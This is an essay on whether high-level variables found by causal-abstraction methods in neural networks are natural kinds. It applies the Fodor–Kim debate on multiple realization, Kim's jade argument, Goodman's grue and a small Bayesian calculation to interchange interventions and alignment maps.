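# Are High-Level Variables in Neural Networks Natural Kinds? Disjunctive Realizers, Projectibility and Causal Abstraction

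## What is a high-level variable in a neural network, and what realizes it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers measure what happens inside a network on many inputs and look for a simpler procedure that the network carries out. They usually describe their findings in terms of that procedure. For example, they might say that a network that adds numbers has a "carry" somewhere in it, or that a language model tracks which name in a sentence is the subject. "Carry" and "subject" are high-level variables, which are variables in a simple algorithm that researchers propose as a description of the network. The network itself holds only lists of numbers, and many different lists count as the single value "carry = 1".

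Philosophers of science have long argued about properties that can be realized by different kinds of physical states. Jerry Fodor thought such a property could be a kind, meaning that its observed instances support predictions about new ones, and Jaegwon Kim disagreed. To apply their argument to neural networks, we first need to establish what a high-level variable is and which states of a network count as its values.

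### Units, layers and activation patterns

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers, and each unit holds one number at a time. To compute each number in a layer, the network multiplies the numbers in the previous layer by weights, adds the products, and usually passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the numbers in the units vary with the input. An activation pattern is the list of numbers that a group of units holds on one input. It can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, called the group's activation space. For two units this space is a plane, and for 768 units it has 768 dimensions.

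Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a network small enough to work through by hand. It computes the logical "and" of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Between input and output it has one layer of two units:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

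The network's prediction is "true" when the output is above zero. (The odd-looking weights are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees.) Four inputs are possible, and they give four patterns:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

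The middle layer's activation space is a plane, but only these four points on it occur when the network runs without intervention.

### Causal models

Researchers compare a network with an algorithm by writing both as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a chosen value, and the variables downstream are then computed as usual.

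*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of adding three digits, x, y and z. The algorithm first computes a running total S = x + y and then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the answer is 6. Setting S to 9 by intervention changes the answer to 9 + 3 = 12, whatever x and y are.

A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are the units, and its mechanisms are the weighted sums. Anyone with access to the network can intervene on it exactly by overwriting a unit's value during a run, whereas nobody has this kind of access to a brain.

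### Constructive abstraction and the value map

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a relation called constructive abstraction to explain when a simple model correctly describes a complicated one. Each high-level variable X is assigned a value map and a group of low-level variables (in a network, a group of units). No unit belongs to two groups, and some belong to none. The value map takes an activation pattern of the group and returns the value of X that the pattern counts as. Every value of X must have at least one pattern, but the map need not assign a value to every pattern.

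With groups and value maps in hand, there are two ways to find out what an intervention does. One can intervene on the network, run it, and translate the resulting state into high-level values. Or one can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if both ways always end in the same place. Writing L for the network, H for the algorithm, i for an intervention on the network, ω(i) for its high-level counterpart and τ for all the value maps applied together, the condition is

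τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that has a counterpart. So the requirement reaches well beyond giving the right answers on ordinary inputs. The two models also have to agree about what would happen if something inside were different.

Value maps discard information. In the addition example, ten pairs of digits, from (0, 9) to (9, 0), give the running total S = 9, and z can be any of ten digits, so 100 of the 1,000 possible inputs share that value. The network may have a different activation pattern for each of these 100 inputs, but the value map sends them all to 9.

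### Changing coordinates first

The units of a trained network seldom divide neatly into groups, one per variable. The "and" network is an example. The obvious algorithm for the task has a variable V₁ that copies the first input, a variable V₂ that copies the second, and an output that is true when both are. Suppose we match V₁ with the unit h₁ and V₂ with h₂. The first input is true in two rows of the table, and h₁ is 0.94 in one and 0.60 in the other, so the value map has to send both numbers to "true". But the two numbers can lead to different predictions. When h₂ is 0.94, which counts as "true" for V₂, an h₁ of 0.94 gives an output of 0.08 and the correct prediction, "true". An h₁ of 0.60 gives an output of −0.26 and the prediction "false", so the match fails.

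Each of the two units carries a mixture of both inputs, and a rotation of the plane by 20 degrees separates them:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

On every input, y₁ now equals x₁ and y₂ equals x₂. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network when its variables are matched with y₁ and y₂ instead of the raw units. This change of axes leaves the network itself unchanged.

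Such a change of coordinates is called an alignment map. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a learned reversible function that exposes variables hidden in the network's activations. It has to be reversible so that a researcher can change a value in the new coordinates, convert back, and let the network continue running. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a system implements an algorithm when the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after it has been translated into new coordinates. They call this relation abstraction-under-translation. The definition depends on which translations are permitted, such as only rotations or any linear map. Researchers disagree about how wide this class can be, since with no limit the relation comes close to being trivial.

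In networks of realistic size, researchers learn the rotation rather than guess it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which freezes the network and uses gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction that also trains networks. It adjusts the rotation so that interventions in the rotated coordinates match the algorithm as often as possible.

### The realizer set

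Put the two maps together and each value of a high-level variable picks out a region of activation space. Let h be an activation pattern, φ the alignment map, φ_X(h) the part of φ(h) that belongs to X's group, and π the value map. The realizer set of the value x is

R(x) = { h : π(φ_X(h)) = x },

that is, every activation pattern that the alignment map followed by the value map sends to x. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, use the mathematicians' word "fiber" for the patterns of a group that share a value, and they note a consequence. An instruction such as "set X to x" has no unique meaning at the level of the network, because any member of the set would carry it out. In their experiment with small synthetic models, two numbers generated each group's pattern and the high-level variable kept only one of them, so patterns that differed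 in the forgotten number fell under the same value. To intervene at all they needed an extra rule for choosing a realizer. They took the one nearest to the current pattern, a choice that draws on information the high-level model does not have.

The definition works as long as the alignment map stays within one layer. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example of a translation that mixes variables from different parts of a circuit. In that example, no set of points in the state space corresponds to the high-level variable's value, and the value can be identified only with the operation on the circuit that sets it.

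In the "and" network, the realizer set of "V₁ is true" is the line y₁ = 1 in the plane of h₁ and h₂. The input (1, 0) produces the point (0.94, 0.34) on that line, and the input (1, 1) produces (0.60, 1.28). The network reaches the other points on the line only if someone overwrites its units.

Researchers treat these two sorts of pattern differently when they construct value maps. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a long formal treatment of the theory, gives the procedure. Researchers run the network and the algorithm on the same input, then assign the value X takes in the algorithm to the pattern that the network's group of units holds. They leave the value map undefined for patterns that no input produces. If two inputs produce the same pattern but different values of X, the procedure fails, and so does the claim of abstraction. A pattern's label therefore comes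 from how the algorithm treats the input that caused it, and patterns with the same label need not resemble one another in any way.

The abstraction of the "and" network is perfect on the four patterns that inputs produce, but it can fail badly on others. Suppose we extend the value map in what looks like the natural way, counting any y₁ above one half as "true". The abstraction is then wrong on many patterns close to the original four. With the second input true, y₁ = 0.6 gives an output of −0.43, so the network predicts "false" where the algorithm outputs "true". With the second input false, y₁ = 1.5 gives 0.12, so the network predicts "true" where the algorithm outputs "false".

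Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern's original 2019 definition of constructive abstraction is stricter. As Sutter and colleagues explain, it requires agreement for every compatible pair of interventions, whether or not any input produces the patterns involved. Their own experiments use a weaker, input-restricted version, which considers only patterns that some input produces. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call a relation of this weaker sort interchange abstraction. Most claims that a network "has" some variable rest on the weaker relation, because that is the one experiments can check.

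### Interchange interventions and their accuracy

The standard experiment is the interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. In the addition example of Geiger, Lu and colleagues, the base is (1, 2, 3), the source is (4, 5, 6), and the hypothesis is that some group of units encodes the sum of the first two numbers. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the pattern in that group, then runs it on the base and overwrites the group with the recorded pattern. In the algorithm, the same exchange replaces a sum of 3 with 9, so the answer is 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, the intervention succeeds. If it still outputs 6, the units probably hold something else, or nothing that the later layers use. With digits from 0 to 9, there are a million ordered pairs of base and source to test.

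When there is an alignment map, the researcher converts the base and source patterns to the new coordinates, swaps only the coordinates that belong to the variable, and converts back before the run continues. In the "and" network, for example, exchanging V₁ with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source changes V₁ from false to true in the algorithm. V₂ is already true, so the algorithm outputs "true". Swapping the raw unit h₁ gives the pattern (0.60, 0.94), and the network predicts "false". Swapping the rotated coordinate for V₁ instead changes the base's rotated coordinates from (0, 1) to (1, 1), which convert back to (0.60, 1.28), and the network predicts "true", as the algorithm does.

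Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. For V₁ in the "and" network, there are sixteen pairs of base and source inputs. The rotated coordinates match on all sixteen, for an IIA of 100%. The raw unit h₁ matches on fifteen, for an IIA of 94%. Many researchers would consider 94% a good result in a large model, but the hypothesis that h₁ realizes V₁ is false.

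The one failure depends on the input (1, 1), because no other input makes h₁ equal to 0.60. Without that input, all nine remaining pairs match and the false hypothesis scores 100%. Even in a network with two units and four inputs, a hypothesis can score perfectly and still fail on an untested realizer. A language model has far more possible inputs than any test set can cover, so the tested realizers are always a sample. *PLOT* (2026), which presents a method for locating variables inside networks, similarly concludes that a high IIA supports the proposed correspondence on the tested pairs but does not by itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction.

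The swap also creates a pattern, (0.60, 0.94), that no single input produces. It combines a number from one input with a number from another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a pattern "divergent" if an intervention pushes it outside the range that natural inputs produce for the intended value. Such patterns can activate otherwise inactive pathways, so the output may match the algorithm partly because of mechanisms the network does not normally use.

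Suppose a researcher has swapped in a thousand realizers of "carry = 1", each from a different sum, and the network's output matched the algorithm's every time. The realizers may have enough in common to give reason to expect the same result from a sum nobody has tried. In that case the realizer set is a kind, or at least behaves like one. Or they may share nothing except the label the value map gave them, and the researcher has a long list of separate facts under one name.

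## Why did Fodor and Kim disagree about kinds with many physical realizers?

Fodor and Kim both thought that every event is at bottom a physical event, and both granted that very different physical states can realize pain in a human, an octopus and a Martian. They disagreed about what this implies for the sciences that study such states. Fodor thought that psychology has its own kinds, which have no counterparts in physics. Kim thought that if the realizers of pain are as different as Fodor supposed, then pain in general is not a kind, and we should not expect to find laws about it.

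### Bridge laws and money

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, was arguing against reductivism, the view that every science will in the end reduce to physics. (A "special science" is any science other than physics, such as economics or psychology.) Suppose economics has a law that S₁ events bring about S₂ events. To reduce it, one needs a physical law and two bridge laws, which connect the terms of economics with the terms of physics:

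law of economics: S₁x → S₂x

bridge laws: S₁x ⇄ P₁x and S₂x ⇄ P₂x

physical law: P₁x → P₂x

The law of economics then follows from the other three. Fodor took laws to connect kinds with kinds, so reductivism implies that every kind in economics corresponds, as a matter of law, to a kind in physics.

His main example against this was Gresham's law. When two sorts of money have the same face value but one is worth more as material, people hoard the more valuable sort and pay with the other. Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, mentions the usual illustration, Germany in the 1920s, where people hoarded gold as paper money poured into the economy. The law is about monetary exchanges, and each one is a physical event. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some dollar bills, and some a signed check. A physical description that fits them all would be a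 long list joined by "or", which Fodor called "wildly disjunctive". He saw almost no chance that such a list picks out a kind in physics. A bridge law would also need a physical term for every monetary system there could be, because laws cover cases that never arise.

Fodor accepted token physicalism, the view that each individual event a science describes is some physical event, so he still counted monetary exchanges as physical. He rejected the stronger claim that each type of event matches a physical type. Token physicalism is trivially true for network variables. Whenever "carry = 1" holds, it holds because some group of units has a particular activation pattern. The dispute is about whether those patterns belong together for any reason besides the label.

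Fodor proposed that a term stands for a kind of a science when it appears in that science's laws. Many events consist of something being within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but by this test they don't form a kind, because no science has a law about them. Fodor also held that a generalization counts as a law only if its terms stand for kinds. He admitted that this is circular and that he did not know how to get out of the circle. He added that people who disagree about the kinds will probably disagree about the laws, for the same reasons.

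A reductionist can try to get round the argument by putting the whole list into the bridge law:

S₁x ⇄ P₁x or P₂x or … or Pₙx

Fodor accepted statements like this as true, and thought physicalism needs nothing stronger, but he denied that they are laws. Each physical realizer of S₁ may lead, by a physical law of its own, to some realizer of S₂, but he did not think that combining those laws produces another law. In his example, it is a law that sunlight falling on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat. But it does not seem to be a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat, even though this follows from the two laws. He added that anyone who insists it is a law needs another way of saying what a kind is.

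This picture also explains why the laws of special sciences have exceptions. Suppose no physical law connects one realizer of S₁ to any realizer of S₂. When that realizer occurs, the law of economics fails while every law of physics holds, and the failure can be explained physically. Economists could remove the exceptions by dividing money into as many kinds as it has physical forms, but Gresham's law would then become an endless list of what happens in monetary system 1, monetary system 2 and so on. Fodor preferred to keep money as a single kind and accept the exceptions.

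The "and" network shows a risk in being so tolerant. The false hypothesis that the unit h₁ carries the first input fails only one of its interchange interventions, and the weights explain that failure, so the hypothesis looks like a law with an exception. Explaining the exceptions therefore does not by itself vindicate the kind.

### Jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, thought that Fodor hadn't explained why a heterogeneous disjunction, a list of unlike things joined by "or", can't appear in a law. If the reason is that it isn't a kind, and it isn't a kind because it can't appear in laws, the explanation is circular. Kim wanted an independent reason, and he looked for one in the example of jade.

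Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade, all of them green, and "Jade is green" looks like a very well confirmed law. They then discover that every sample was jadeite. The samples strongly support "Jadeite is green" but have no bearing on "Nephrite is green". So they do not support "Jade is green" in the way people had thought, even though each sample was a green piece of jade.

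"Jade is green" is not projectible. A generalization that Fs are G is projectible if finding Fs that are G gives some reason to expect the next F to be G. Without projectibility, one can establish a generalization only by checking every case, as one might establish that all the coins in one's pocket are copper. "Jade is green" does pass another familiar test for laws, because it supports counterfactuals. If this pebble were jade, it would be jadeite or nephrite, and either way it would be green. Kim concluded that passing this test isn't enough to make a generalization a law, and that jade is a disjunction of two kinds and not itself a kind.

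He also had a more formal argument, which philosophers have discussed at least as much. Block (1996) retells it with a medical example in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*. Suppose we have 50,000 records of ibuprofen helping people with rheumatoid arthritis, and no contrary cases.

1. The records strongly confirm "Ibuprofen helps people who have arthritis".
2. Everyone who has arthritis also has arthritis-or-lupus. If that disjunction were projectible, the same records would strongly confirm "Ibuprofen helps people who have arthritis or lupus".
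3. This second statement entails "Ibuprofen helps people who have lupus".
4. Whatever a well-confirmed statement entails is itself well confirmed.
5. So the records strongly confirm that ibuprofen helps people who have lupus.

But the records contain no information about lupus, so the argument must be faulty. Kim blamed the assumption in step 2 that the disjunction is projectible. If it were, anyone could easily confirm a generalization about any kind by using "or" to add that kind to a well-supported generalization.

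One objection is that the argument proves too much, because any kind can be split into a disjunction. Emeralds, for instance, are either African or non-African, and perhaps all our samples came from Africa. Kim answered that a disjunction causes trouble only when it joins unlike kinds. "African or non-African emerald" is just another name for emeralds, which resemble one another in the ways that matter for their color. Jadeite and nephrite lack the right sort of similarity.

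### Both kinds or neither

Kim then used this against Fodor. Suppose N_h realizes pain in humans, N_r in reptiles and N_m in Martians, and let N be the property of having any one of the three. Given the laws of nature, a creature is in pain exactly when it has N, so pain and N are "nomically equivalent". Fodor regarded N as far too heterogeneous to be a kind. Kim asked why, given this equivalence, pain should count as a kind if N does not.

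Block states the result as a dilemma in which both options favor the reductionist. Either pain and N are both kinds or neither is. If both are kinds, a bridge law can connect them, and Fodor's objection to reduction disappears. If neither is a kind, Fodor has no general science of pain to defend.

The dilemma still applies if N cannot appear in a law. It requires lawful equivalence only in the sense that the equivalence holds in every situation the laws allow. As Block points out, many statements meet that condition without resembling laws. For example, all metals either expand when heated or consist of green cheese. This follows from a law about metals, so it could not be false while the laws stay as they are.

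Kim also argued that pain is still a disjunctive property when it is described more abstractly. Functionalists, who define mental states by their typical causes and effects, often say that pain is the property of having some property that plays a certain causal role. Kim replied that if N_h, N_r and N_m are the only properties that play the role, then having a property that plays it is just having N_h or N_r or N_m.

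Fodor could answer that replacing an expression with an equivalent one can turn a true statement of the form "it is a law that..." into a false one. His example of sunlight and friction relies on this point. Pain could then appear in laws even though N could not. Kim thought this answer identified a problem without solving it. If two terms apply to the same cases in every lawful situation, someone still has to explain why one belongs in laws and the other does not.

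The dilemma alone doesn't settle whether both properties are kinds or neither is. Kim argued further for neither, using what he called the Causal Inheritance Principle. When a mental property is present on some occasion because a physical realizer P is present, that instance of the mental property has exactly the causal powers of P. Kim said that denying this means believing in causal powers that magically emerge at a higher level. He added a principle that Fodor also accepted, that sciences sort things into kinds by their causal powers. If the realizers of pain differ in their causal powers, then pains with different realizers belong to different kinds, and pain divides into as many kinds as it has realizers.

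Kim's example was the generalization that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety reactions. Suppose psychologists have confirmed it many times in humans. It holds for humans because of how the human brain is wired. Martians have different wiring, so the human evidence gives us no reason to expect it to hold for them.

The disagreement seems to depend mainly on how unlike two realizers must be before their causal powers count as different. Fodor had already pointed out that neurological events of different types can have the same behavioral consequences, and that neurology might well explain why. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* notes that several critics of Kim make a related point: two states that both qualify as pain must share at least the effects that qualify them. But the definition of pain already guarantees those effects, and it may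 guarantee little else. Block illustrates this with "dormitivity", the property of causing sleep. Secobarbital and diazepam are chemically different drugs that both cause sleep. If every sleeping drug we had tested was secobarbital, and every sample caused cancer, Kim would say that we had learned nothing about diazepam. (Block himself thinks we would have learned a little, because he takes being a kind to be a matter of degree.) So Fodor needs the realizers to share effects beyond those that qualify them as realizers.

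### Local reduction

Kim did not think that psychology was finished. He proposed to restrict each bridge law to one type of physical structure, S:

S → (M ⇄ P)

If something has structure S, then it has the mental property M exactly when it has the physical property P. Human pain then reduces to N_h, reptile pain to N_r, and Martian pain to N_m. A psychological theory that is true of all three species reduces to a different physical theory for each. Human psychology can be a proper science because humans happen to be physically alike in the relevant ways. Psychology in general is just the collection of human, reptilian and Martian theories.

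Kim offered two ways to treat pain as such. One is to accept disjunctive kinds and count pain among them. The other is to say that "pain" expresses a concept, with shared rules for applying the word, but that no single property in the world corresponds to it. On this second view people still have pains, just as there are tables even though there are no laws about tables as such. Kim recommended neither, but he advised anyone who insists on a general psychology to be careful with their inductions.

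This kind of piecemeal reduction has a respectable precedent in thermodynamics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes how several philosophers appealed to temperature, which is one thing in a gas, another in a solid, and another in a plasma. Even a vacuum can have a temperature, though it contains no molecules. Nobody concludes from these differences that the reduction of thermodynamics failed.

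### Weak points in Kim's argument

Kim accused Fodor of arguing in a circle, but Kim is open to the same charge. In a footnote to the jade example, he defines two kinds as heterogeneous with respect to each other if and only if their disjunction is not a kind. This definition makes the claim that a disjunction of heterogeneous kinds is not a kind true by stipulation, so the claim cannot explain anything.

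The footnote does not defeat Kim's argument, though. He does call jadeite and nephrite heterogeneous, but the jade example does not depend on that word. It rests on the judgment that a pile of green jadeite is no evidence about nephrite, which most people share before they have any theory of kinds. This is an advance on Fodor's circle. But the difficulty returns when Kim explains why African emeralds are evidence about other emeralds. He appeals to an "appropriate" similarity and says only that we believe it is there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as the main shortcoming of the confirmation argument. The argument cannot separate harmless disjunctions from harmful ones, and to do that we have to look at the things themselves.

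Step 4 of the ibuprofen argument also needs care, because a slightly looser version leads to absurd conclusions. Suppose a theory predicts an observation, and the observation confirms the theory. If we add any other claim to the theory, such as that the moon is hollow, the enlarged theory makes the same prediction, so the observation confirms it too. Since the enlarged theory entails that the moon is hollow, the observation also confirms that. Block explains that the word "well" prevents this result, because evidence confirms a statement well only when it bears on the whole statement. But then the principle already contains most of the conclusion, since the complaint about "arthritis or lupus" was that the evidence bears on only one half of it. Block doesn't mind this, provided the principle is true.

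The dilemma depends on Kim's assumption that if two properties are nomically equivalent, either both are projectible or neither is. Block observes that this is false on the ordinary understanding of evidence, because a person who doesn't know that pain and N go together can have good reason to expect pain in the next case and no reason to expect N. Kim therefore needs an objective notion of evidential support, one that doesn't depend on whether anyone knows about the equivalence. Block assumes for the sake of argument that there is such a notion. This gap in the argument matters less in a neural network, because the value map specifies the equivalence, so a researcher who has the map knows which patterns count as "carry = 1".

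Derk Pereboom and Hilary Kornblith, who sided with Fodor, looked for a better reason to exclude disjunctions and proposed that laws explain things and open-ended lists do not. If we ask why Mary walked down the street, it helps to hear that she wanted ice cream and believed she could buy some there, but not that she was in physical state P₁ or P₂ or P₃, and so on. Jaworski (2002), in *Multiple-Realizability, Explanation and the Disjunctive Move*, agrees that the second answer is unhelpful but argues that the example doesn't show why. The answer is disjunctive, open-ended and in physical vocabulary, and any of these could be the reason. What counts as a relevant answer also depends on who is asking. A list of activation patterns would be useless to someone who wants to know why a calculator wrote 12, but it might be what an engineer needs to repair it.

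### Open and closed disjunctions

Fodor replied to Kim in a 1997 paper, published in the same volume as Block's. According to Block, Fodor thought Kim had overlooked a difference between jade and pain. Jade is a closed disjunction because only the substances that actually are jade, which as far as we know are jadeite and nephrite, could have been jade. Pain is an open disjunction because a silicon creature could be in pain, even if none ever has been, and its state would then be one of the disjuncts.

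Block thinks the difference helps Kim. If pain is open, the disjunction equivalent to pain must include every possible realizer, and that list seems even less likely to be projectible than a list of two minerals.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reply also appeals to scientific method. Scientists try to formulate the strongest generalizations that their evidence supports. A law about pain is stronger than one that replaces pain with an open-ended list of its realizers, so good method favors the law about pain. This advice is sensible but does not show that disjunctive kinds don't exist, and the encyclopedia notes that Fodor recognized this.

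The "and" network is a small test of who is right. On the closed list of patterns that inputs produce, the algorithm describes the network without error. If the list is opened so that any pattern with y₁ above one half counts as "true", the algorithm is wrong about many of the added patterns, and the generalization fails, as Block would expect. Opening the list needn't always have this effect, and the generalization might still hold in a network with a sharper threshold.

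Fodor also wrote in his 1997 paper that he did not know why there is anything except physics, that is, why countless interactions among particles should produce stable regularities about pain or money. Loewer takes this to show that Fodor regarded the kinds and laws of the special sciences as something over and above the facts of physics, a view Loewer finds immensely implausible. He contrasts it with a more modest position, on which physics fixes all the laws there are and the special sciences describe, in their own vocabulary, the patterns that matter to us. For a neural network, only the modest position is credible. The weights and inputs determine everything the network does, including whether the patterns under one label behave alike, so the carry adds no further fact.

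### Does Gresham's law need metal?

Fodor held that the truth of a generalization in economics doesn't depend on whether its realizers have anything physical in common. Todorović and Bregant (2025), in *Sacrificing Natural Kinds*, dispute this for his own example, Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives out good. In the early 1390s the Duchess of Brabant set up a mint close to her rival, the Count of Flanders, and had it strike coins that looked like his but contained slightly less metal. Ordinary people accepted both, but experts who could tell them apart could melt down the better coins, recast them as the lighter ones, and keep the leftover metal. This takes good money out of circulation, and nobody can do it with shells or checks. Todorović and Bregant conclude that Gresham's law has a single physical realizer, metal, and that "money" only seemed to be multiply realized because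 economists left the background conditions unstated.

They are probably right that Gresham's law does not hold for every sort of money. But their stronger claim, that it would almost certainly fail for any material except metal, does not fit well with the German case, in which the bad money was paper and only the hoarded money was metal. The objection also does limited damage to Fodor's argument, because he invited readers who disliked Gresham's law to substitute any true generalization from a future economics. He still cannot assume that a generalization holds across all the realizers of a kind just because economics has a name for the kind, so someone has to check each generalization separately.

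Todorović and Bregant also deny that a term must stand for a natural kind because it appears in a law. Scientific laws contain terms for ideal gases and frictionless planes, which do not exist. They would call the terms of the special sciences "scientific kinds", which are useful for explanation and somewhat arbitrary. This may well be a better use of the word "kind" than Fodor's, but it doesn't answer Kim's question, since a collector who has only seen jadeite still needs to know what to expect of nephrite.

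### Alternative mechanisms within one system

So far the realizers have differed from one species to another. Early in his paper, Kim briefly considers a case much closer to neural networks, in which one system can realize the same state in several ways. He imagines an engineer designing a system with a certain psychology. To control each psychological state, the engineer needs a physical state that occurs in the system exactly when the psychological state does. Kim allows that the engineer might want some flexibility and give the system alternative mechanisms for the same psychological state. The physical state is then a disjunction, and the psychological state is present whenever at least one of the mechanisms is active. For simplicity, Kim assumes that his three realizers of pain are not disjunctive in this way, and he remarks that it makes little difference at what stage one faces the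 issue.

Local reduction restricts a law to one type of structure. This works when the realizer varies with the structure, so that knowing we have a human in front of us tells us which realizer to expect. A trained network has one structure, and only the activation pattern varies with the input, so restricting a law to that structure may not tell us which realizer to expect. The philosopher Terence Horgan raised this possibility for brains in 1993, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He suggested that a mental state might have radically different realizers even in one person at a single moment, but stressed that nobody knew whether this was so. Researchers can check this in a network by examining its activations.

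Suppose a network adds two digits, and 45 of the 100 possible pairs produce a carry. One group of units, A, becomes active when both digits are 5 or more, which covers 25 of those pairs. A different group, B, handles the other 20 by an unrelated route. Kim's restricted law is then that, in this network, the carry is 1 exactly when A or B is active. The law is still disjunctive, even though it is restricted to one network. If a researcher tests only pairs in which both digits are at least 5, and every interchange intervention succeeds, the researcher is in the same position as the collector whose jade was all jadeite, and has no evidence yet about pairs that B handles, such as 9 + 3.

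One could restrict the law again, to inputs on which both digits are at least 5. Kim would probably not object, since he grants that structure types may have to be very fine, and even that one individual may fall under different types at different times. But the network's structure is the same for 7 + 8 as for 9 + 3, so the law would no longer be restricted to a type of structure. It is also hard to see where to stop, because the next law might cover only 7 + 8, and then each law would describe a single input. Ronald Endicott made the corresponding objection about minds. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, types can become so narrow that we are no longer reducing types, only identifying one particular event with another. Fodor made much the same complaint about dividing up money.

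Still, it would be a mistake to think that many realizers in one system always mean trouble. A single volume of gas can have the same temperature with its molecules in indefinitely many different arrangements. Physicists don't need a list joined by "or" to deal with this, because all the arrangements have the same mean kinetic energy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the case as a textbook reduction. The variable V₁ in the "and" network is similar. Its two natural realizers, (0.94, 0.34) and (0.60, 1.28), are some distance apart, but y₁ equals 1 at both, and in the rotated coordinates the network's output is

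output = 1.28y₁ + 0.60y₂ − 1.8

So the rest of the network responds to y₁ in the same way whichever realizer is present. The two patterns are like African and non-African emeralds, and Kim's argument does not apply to them.

Whether the invented adding network can be rescued in the same way depends on how its later layers use A and B. One can always define a new coordinate that equals 1 whenever A or B is active. Kim anticipated this sort of move when he introduced the letter N for his three realizers of pain, and he warned that a simpler expression does not remove the heterogeneity. If the later layers add the activity of A and B and use only the total, the new coordinate measures something the network uses, as y₁ does, but if they treat A and B separately, it is only a shorter way of writing "A or B".

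## When does evidence about one realizer count as evidence about another?

The collector has seen only jadeite, and the researcher has tested only group A. Each has had a long run of successes, but the words "jade" and "carry" also cover cases they haven't examined. They can't tell from the successes alone what to expect in those cases. In the 1950s, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented color to show why.

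### Grue

A thing is grue if it was first examined before the year 2000 and is green, or if it was not examined before 2000 and is blue. Every emerald examined before 2000 was green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence fitted "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first generalization implies that emeralds first examined later are green, and the second implies that they are blue. Nobody would have predicted blue, but the emeralds already examined don't explain why.

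Goodman argued that whether "grue" or "green" has a date hidden in it depends on which words one starts with. A thing is bleen if it was examined before 2000 and is blue, or was not examined before 2000 and is green. Someone brought up on "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "examined before 2000 and grue, or not examined before 2000 and bleen", and would think "green" was the word with a date in it. Goodman's own solution was that we project "green" because people have projected it many times before. This describes our habits fairly well, but it can't help much with a grouping of activation patterns that nobody had made until a researcher trained an alignment map.

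Value maps can have the same defect. One map might correctly label the patterns from a thousand tested sums as "carry = 1" or "carry = 0", while a second gives those patterns the same labels but reverses the first map's labels on all others. Every experiment so far would support both maps.

Block borrows Donald Davidson's idea that "grue" itself may not be the problem. Let an emerire be an emerald if it was discovered before 2000 and a sapphire otherwise. If emeralds are green and sapphires are blue, then all emerires are grue, and Block thinks this generalization is arguably projectible. Projectibility therefore belongs to hypotheses, because whether a property projects depends on the property it is paired with. The "arguably" is needed because green emeralds are no evidence about sapphires, so the hypothesis about emerires needs two separate bodies of evidence, as one about "arthritis or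 lupus" would.

Whether "carry = 1" is projectible depends on what we want to project. Testing a thousand realizers might give us good evidence that swapping in the next one will change the tens digit, but no evidence about which units will be active in it.

### Jade in numbers

Kim judged that green jadeite has no bearing on nephrite. A small calculation shows what happens if we allow that it might have some.

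Suppose jadeite and nephrite each have an unknown frequency of being green. A collector gives credence 1/2 to the hypothesis that they share one frequency and 1/2 to the hypothesis that their frequencies are independent. Under both hypotheses, the collector initially treats every frequency from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

The collector now examines n jadeites and all of them are green. If the frequency is θ, the probability of this is θⁿ, and the average over all values of θ is

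∫₀¹ θⁿ dθ = 1/(n+1).

By the same calculation, the probability of n+1 green jadeites in a row is 1/(n+2). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next jadeite is green, given that the first n were:

P(next jadeite green) = (n+1)/(n+2).

This is the same on both hypotheses. For nephrite they differ. If the two minerals share a frequency, the next nephrite is green with probability (n+1)/(n+2) as well. If their frequencies are independent, the collector knows nothing about nephrite and the probability is still 1/2. With half the credence on each hypothesis,

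P(next nephrite green) = ½ · (n+1)/(n+2) + ½ · ½ = (3n+4)/(4n+8).

| Green jadeites so far | Next jadeite green | Next nephrite green |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 0.6667 | 0.5833 |
| 10 | 0.9167 | 0.7083 |
| 100 | 0.9902 | 0.7451 |
| 1,000 | 0.9990 | 0.7495 |

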